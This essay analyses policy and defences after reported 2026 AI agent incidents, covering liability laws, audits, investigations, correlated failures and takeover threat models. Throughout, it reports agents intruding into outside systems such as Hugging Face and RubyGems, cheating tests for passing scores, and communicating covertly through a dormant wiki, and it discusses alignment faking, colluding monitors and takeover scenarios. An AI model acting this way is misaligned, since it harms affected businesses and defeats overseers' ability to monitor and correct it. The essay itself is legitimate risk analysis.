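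Existing data-breach law may oblige the merchant to warn its customers, but the merchant can warn them only once it knows about the intrusion. After California began investigating, OpenAI said it had notified affected organisations, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A smaller developer with less public attention might not notify anyone. Lawmakers could fix this with a short rule requiring developers to promptly tell any outsider whose system their agent entered, whatever the size of the loss.

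A large developer that fails to report faces a modest penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty is always less than 0.2% of its revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue under either law, but the merchant keeps any claim it has under ordinary liability law.

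### What an audit can establish

In Illinois, a large developer will have to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

These audits will check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework and the law's other requirements. The framework must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use, which should bring tests like OpenAI's within the audit. But the law leaves much of the detail to the developer, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. An audit is still useful to the merchant's lawyer, because a developer that ignored its own framework will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care.

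California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September, CIO Dive reports. Under the final text of SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive. Earlier drafts protected developers much more. One made certification a defence to liability, and a later one had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The victim would have had to do so using records held by the developer.

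AB 1405 is meant to keep auditors independent of the companies they audit. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not review their own work or assign someone who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months. They must also state what they could not examine. The audited company still pays the auditor and receives the report, so outsiders may never see it.

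### Investigations and the White House accord

The FTC is meanwhile investigating OpenAI and Anthropic under older laws. It confirmed the inquiry on 30 September but had not said whether it had found any violation when Keith (2026) reported on it the next day in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. In mid-October it sent both companies formal demands for documents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands run to more than 50 pages each and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath.

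The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and has used this power against firms that failed to secure consumers' data. That power is less suited to an intrusion into a business that never bought anything from the developer.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. He argued in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks by their models "during model testing and development" as well as after release. If a court agreed, its ruling could matter more to the merchant than the new reporting laws. The subpoena only compels OpenAI to provide information and does not mean investigators have found a violation. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier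 models unless a third party oversees it, according to *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* (Tom's Hardware).

On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to "robust internal controls". It gives the merchant no right to compensation or information, and it places no obligation on companies that didn't sign. However, if a company falsely told customers that it was keeping the commitment, the FTC might treat the claim as deceptive.

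### The case against new duties

Opponents of new rules argue that existing law already gives developers enough reason to be careful. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said developers face "incredible liabilities" if their models do damage, and that unsafe laboratories should shut down. This argument is persuasive where a victim can find the developer, prove fault and collect the money, but less so for the merchant, who may be unable to find the developer, or for a catastrophe, where nobody could collect the full amount.

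A second objection is that each state adds its own rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York allows 72 hours for a report while California's earlier frontier AI law allows 15 days, and that such differences conflict with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. Engineers handling an emergency should not have to fill in several versions of the same form. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially harmonised. New York and Illinois also let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead, if state officials approve one. More than 20 state attorneys general have asked Congress to regulate.

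President Trump objects to "overly burdensome regulation" because it would slow a technology he considers vital to US national interests. Delays do cause harm, especially to defenders waiting for better tools. Requiring official approval before every test could cause a lot of delay, but a duty to tell the merchant that an agent has entered its records would cause very little.

Some lawmakers propose reducing developers' liability in exchange for openness. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers would gain certainty, and the public would learn more about their precautions. But a developer that published these documents would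 owe nothing for critical harms caused by ordinary carelessness, even though liability already gives developers too little reason to prevent the most serious harms.

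## How much misalignment outside defences can tolerate

Liability, monitoring and backups can all work well against an occasional purchasing agent that enters the wrong records. They might not work against a million such agents, or against one that is far better at hacking than anybody the timber merchant could hire. How much misalignment they can tolerate depends on five conditions:

1. The share of agents that are misaligned.
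2. How capable those agents are compared with the defenders.
3. How far agents fail together, and how far safeguards do.
4. How fast the harm happens.
5. Whether anybody can undo it.

These conditions interact, so there is no single safe percentage of misaligned agents. A market could survive one agent in ten cheating on plywood orders if merchants noticed within a day and could get refunds, but one agent in a billion would be too many if it could start a pandemic.

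### Numbers, capability, speed and repair

Even a tiny share of misaligned agents can be a large number. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in November that within four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). If there were a billion agents and one in a million were misaligned, there would be 1,000 misaligned agents, more than attacked Hugging Face. Chassang's one-third threshold doesn't apply here, because it concerns trade rather than intrusion.

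Some defences weaken more than others as agents become more capable. Human reviewers and AI monitors have to understand what an agent is doing, and may fail once it is much more capable than they are. A backup on a disconnected disk does not depend on anyone understanding the agent, because no agent can alter the disk over a network. An agent might still persuade an employee to plug the disk in.

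Agents might also defeat the defenders without being more capable than them. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated.

Responding quickly matters most when harm compounds. Suppose an agent uses each machine it enters to get into another, so that the number of compromised machines doubles every six hours. Starting from one machine, it will have 16 after 24 hours and 256 after 48. Responding after 24 hours instead of 48 therefore prevents 94% of the intrusions, whereas it would prevent only half if the agent entered machines at a steady rate.

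Defenders can tolerate some successful attacks, and learn from them, when people can undo the harm. If they stop 99% of serious attacks, their chance of stopping 100 in a row is only about 37%, so at least one will probably succeed. They can restore a lost database and repair the flaw, but they can't undo deaths. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano described the harms from the Hugging Face breach and similar events as very small, but he thinks that much more powerful systems might cause irreversible harm.

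### Agents that share a model

Suppose a market has 100 agents, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned. The expected number of misaligned agents is ten, whether or not their chances are independent. If they are independent, the probability that a majority are misaligned is below one in a trillion trillion. But if all 100 are copies of one model that is either aligned or not, there is a 10% chance that every agent is misaligned.

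Most real markets would be somewhere in between. The table adds a case in which five models with independent flaws each run 20 of the agents.

| Agents | At least one misaligned | More than a third misaligned | A majority misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent agents | 99.997% | Less than one in ten billion | Practically zero |
| Five models, 20 agents each | 41% | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| 100 copies of one model | 10% | 10% | 10% |

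Using several models therefore helps only some defences. It makes a misaligned majority much less likely, which helps in a market whose agents vote or discipline one another. It barely helps a defence that fails once a third of the agents are misaligned. It makes matters worse if a single misaligned agent can do irreversible harm, because the chance of having at least one rises from 10% to 41%. A hospital where one bad edit could be disastrous might do better to use one carefully tested model for that task.

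Most of the agents of July 2026 ran on the same research model, yet roughly 500 of the 1,200 did not join the attack on Hugging Face. Copies of a model share tendencies, so their behaviour is correlated, but they can still behave differently because they see different material and face different tasks.

Communication between agents makes them behave more alike. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that some agents risked their own test scores to run experiments because the results might help the group. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had earlier used a largely dormant German programmers' wiki to trade answers, leaving about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 identities. An estimate of how often one agent misbehaves alone would be of little use in predicting how such a group behaves.

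### Safeguards that share a weakness

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Suppose the timber merchant has five, and each misses 20% of intrusions. If they fail independently, an intrusion gets past all five only 0.032% of the time, or about once in 3,000 attempts. But suppose one administrator's password can switch off all five, and intruders have this password in 5% of cases. Then at least 5% of intrusions succeed, more than 150 times as many as before.

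Adding a sixth safeguard that depends on the same password would hardly change this rate, but adding one that doesn't, and that also misses 20% of intrusions, would cut it to about 1%. Even if the new safeguard missed half of intrusions, it would roughly halve the rate. The merchant should therefore care more about how a new safeguard differs from the existing ones than about how well it performs alone.

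Safeguards inside the model may overlap a great deal. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for aligning models:

- training on human ratings of a model's answers
- training on another AI system's ratings
- using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model
- having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge
- finding and changing a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty
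- building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems and then trains a stronger one on the results

They then asked which techniques might fail under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't pay the extra cost of safety | 2 of 7 | 1 |
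| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 of 7 | 1 |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | 4 of 7 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3 of 7 | 1 |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | 4 of 7 | 0 |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | 4 of 7 | 0 |
| Models carry over what they learned in dangerous ways | 6 of 7 | 0 |

The two techniques based on ratings and the one with a weaker supervisor require the fewest resources, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. A developer that used all three would have much less protection than it would get from three safeguards with separate weaknesses. Debate and changing internal representations share only the last of the seven, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, though nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

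Dung and Mai base these judgements on theory and published research, and call them exploratory. They mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both, which would make the overlap larger. They also count weaknesses without estimating how likely each is, so a technique with one probable weakness could be more dangerous than one with five unlikely ones.

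Dung and Mai set aside monitoring and governance, so their results don't directly show how far outside defences overlap. They regard these measures as promising additions to training because the measures work so differently from it. A locked database, for example, protects its contents whether or not a model has learned to pretend to be aligned. But three of the seven conditions would still matter. Merchants may refuse to pay for precautions, an AI monitor may collude with the agents it watches, and a jump in capability could defeat access controls, monitors and human reviewers at the same time.

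### Byrnes: defenders have to follow rules

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made an early version of the pessimistic case in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He supposed that some developers learn to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) under control while others build systems that escape it, and asked whether the controlled systems could protect everybody. He doubted it, because an escaped system can steal resources, lie to people, and cause blackouts, wars or pandemics. Defenders also have to win the agreement of people with different beliefs and goals, which an escaped system doesn't need to do.

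Byrnes' argument could hold with a single misaligned agent, but it needs three premises. Somebody has to build an uncontrolled AGI even though others know how to avoid doing so. Attack has to be easier than defence in at least one field where a single successful attack would be disastrous. And the defenders have to remain bound by law, property rights and public opinion even when the danger is clear.

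The first premise is easy to accept, because if a rule of caution depends on every developer following it, one will eventually ignore it. The third is less certain, because governments give themselves exceptional powers in wars and epidemics, and could let defenders act on other people's machines. Defenders also gain a lot from acting lawfully, including money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the firms that own the machines. The strength of the second premise varies by field, and it looks strongest in biology.

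### Biology and the limits of patching

A software repair can reach millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be manufactured, kept cold in transit and given to people who are willing to take it. If we apply the exposure calculation for software flaws to a virus, the share of people a remedy reaches in time may stay low even if AI designs the vaccine in an afternoon. Deaths cannot be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup, and a virus can keep spreading after people have switched off the agent that designed it.

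Suppose ten people catch a new virus, infections double every week, and a vaccine takes 14 weeks to reach the public. By then there would be about 164,000 infections. If masks and cleaner indoor air slowed the doubling to every two weeks, there would be about 1,300. General measures like these could therefore do more than discovering a vaccine sooner, but only if people had bought the masks and installed the air filters before the outbreak.

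An agent planning a biological attack would need materials, a laboratory and probably people to do the work, none of which it would need for hacking. Suppliers could screen its orders, and staff could ask questions. Kapoor and Narayanan single out cyberattacks as an urgent danger because agents can carry them out autonomously, but they also want investment in defences against biological and military risks.

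Those obstacles may shrink. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI has improved in biology much as it has in programming, where within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. People made those attempts, but a misaligned agent with the same knowledge could try to recruit people or deceive a laboratory.

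Success in other fields would not compensate for a failure to stop a pandemic. Extra layers of defence reduce the danger only if they work against the same attack, so a country with five good safeguards against hacking and none against pandemics is still undefended against a pandemic.

### Christiano: the attack on Hugging Face with further escalation

Christiano made a broader case for pessimism in three Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent training models on human ratings and now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is looking for a fallback in case current methods fail. He also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

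In a piece published with Wiblin, Christiano defines an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with nobody able to stop them. He sees a high risk of this within three years. He thinks the odds would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects them to be more careful, but still considers the risk exceptionally high.

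He thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

Christiano's argument needs four premises:

- AI soon does much of the research that improves AI, so capabilities rise faster than defences.
- Training keeps producing models that cheat for high scores, and attempts to correct them often teach them to cheat more cleverly.
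- Large numbers of these models come to see people as obstacles and act together against them.
- People cannot shut the models down in time, because the models have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics or weapons.

Christiano offers some evidence for the first. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said AI systems now complete about 40% of a set of freelance jobs of about ten hours each to an acceptable standard, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. He puts the chance of sustained acceleration at around two thirds, up from one half two months earlier, but has little confidence in the data. He also said that three METR researchers who spent weeks examining Anthropic's private data reached a similar conclusion but could not publish their results, so outsiders can't check them.

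The second premise has support from the July attack, where the tasks rewarded a passing score and agents looked for ways to cheat. The third has much less support. Nobody has reported agents trying to take permanent control from people, and cheating on a test is far less extreme than fighting everyone who might interfere. Christiano would reply that a model that pursues a high score would benefit from removing anyone who could lower it, once it is strong enough to succeed. That prediction is coherent, but nothing that happened in 2026 has tested it.

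Infobae reports that in September Christiano estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15% chance within three. He calls any such number a subjective opinion, so the exact odds deserve little weight. But even the lower estimates would justify expensive precautions, since people insure their houses against much smaller risks.

If Christiano is right about capability, people will not be able to follow the work of AI systems, so defenders will also have to rely on other AI systems to review it. That would make the objection that such defence is circular much harder to answer than it is for a single software flaw that a maintainer can test.

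### Amodei: the same conduct in stronger agents

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up with capabilities. In a passage quoted by Tom's Guide in *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked machines), which he thinks could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

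Amodei assumes agents with roughly the misalignment they showed in July, but greater capability. Unlike Christiano's argument, his doesn't require agents to develop any new hostility towards people. He also assumes that defences improve too slowly to close the gap, and that the swarm can find enough computing power and get into enough different systems.

Security specialists disagree about the last of these. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes several who doubt it. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it is made up of so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, points out that an ordinary botnet costs little to run, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs models and a lot of computing power. Even agents running on open models,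 which no provider can cut off, need computing power that somebody has to pay for or the agents have to steal.

Others told Sabin that a swarm would not need to control everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thinks persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. This scenario is more plausible than a total takeover and is another example of correlated failure, this time among the victims. Thousands of firms that use the same provider can each be well defended and still fail at the same time. Most of these specialists, including the sceptics, work for companies that sell security, so commercial interest doesn't explain why they disagree.

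Amodei believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, the Los Angeles Times reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and societies. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that a year or two would be nearly enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so probably an agreement with China, whose developers would otherwise catch up. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations. Amodei considers such a pause infeasible and undesirable.

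This disagreement affects how good outside defences have to be. Suppose they have a 2% chance each year of failing catastrophically. The total risk is then about 4% over two years and about 26% over 15 years. Defences that are good enough for a short programme of alignment work could be inadequate if that work takes a generation.

### The continuity hypothesis

The optimistic case starts from the same incidents. One of Kapoor and Narayanan's central claims, the continuity hypothesis, is that dangerous conduct will appear while agents are still weak, so people will have time to respond before it can do serious harm. They think the clumsy agents of 2026 support this claim. Even the fairly small harms provoked a fierce public reaction, for which they give the AI safety community some credit.

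There are reasons to expect misaligned systems to act before they are sure of winning. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an agent that expects its developer to replace it soon may prefer a small chance of success to none. An agent may also be overconfident, or may have a limited aim that doesn't require it to defeat anyone. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get a passing score on a test, so they had no reason to wait for a stronger generation of models.

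The hypothesis also requires that somebody notice the early misconduct, and that companies and governments respond before the next, stronger agents arrive. The record on detection in 2026 is mixed. According to Franzen, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a widely used store of software packages, in May, but the public did not learn of their role until September. Researchers have found at least ten other websites that the agents used for unauthorised communication, and the full extent remains unknown. The delay is more worrying because these agents were not hiding very carefully.

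Responding is even harder. OpenAI, for example, continued its tests despite warnings in May and June. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves leave open whether the public reaction will change how companies behave.

Gradual change can also be quick. The rise from under 2% to about 40% on freelance jobs may have involved no sudden jump, but an institution that sets its budget once a year would have had one chance to react. Gradual change gives people warning, but how long they have to react depends on the pace of progress, which Kapoor and Narayanan underestimated in cybersecurity.

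### Telling the two cases apart

Both the optimistic and the pessimistic case predicted visible, clumsy misconduct in 2026. An optimist sees an early warning that did little harm, while Christiano says people have seen roughly what they might expect to see shortly before something very bad happens. If both cases predicted such incidents with equal confidence, the incidents should not change anybody's view of which case is right.

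The modest damage at Hugging Face doesn't help decide between them either, since Amodei's claim is about what stronger agents would have done. The calls for a slowdown won't help until it is clear whether companies follow them.

| What to watch | Fits the optimistic case | Fits the pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag as agents improve | Stays the same or shortens | Lengthens |
| Hiding from people | Stays rare and clumsy | Becomes common, and people discover it mostly by accident |
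| Retraining after an incident | Misconduct also falls where the model sees no monitor | Misconduct falls only where the model expects a monitor |
| Agents' aims | Stay limited to the task | Include staying in operation or disabling human oversight |
| Damage from the worst incidents | Grows slowly enough for defences to adapt | Jumps before defences adapt |

Detection lag is hard to measure from real incidents. Shorter known lags could mean that detection has improved, or that the best-hidden agents are no longer being found and counted. Planted intrusions avoid this problem. Hospitals and software firms could hire testers to send agents into a copy of their systems without telling the staff on duty, then record how many intrusions the staff found within a day. If the testers repeated this with each new generation of models, a falling detection rate would be a warning before any real damage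 occurred. The planted agents would have to try to hide, or the results would overstate how well staff detect intrusions.

People also need to tell AI incidents from ordinary faults. In November 2026, Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase all had disruptions, and the US homeland security secretary relayed a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations linked the aviation disruption to a router installation, while JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity. Officials and the companies reported no evidence of malicious AI activity. Counting those disruptions as attacks would have made the pessimistic case look stronger than it was, while mistaking a real attack for a router fault would make it look weaker.
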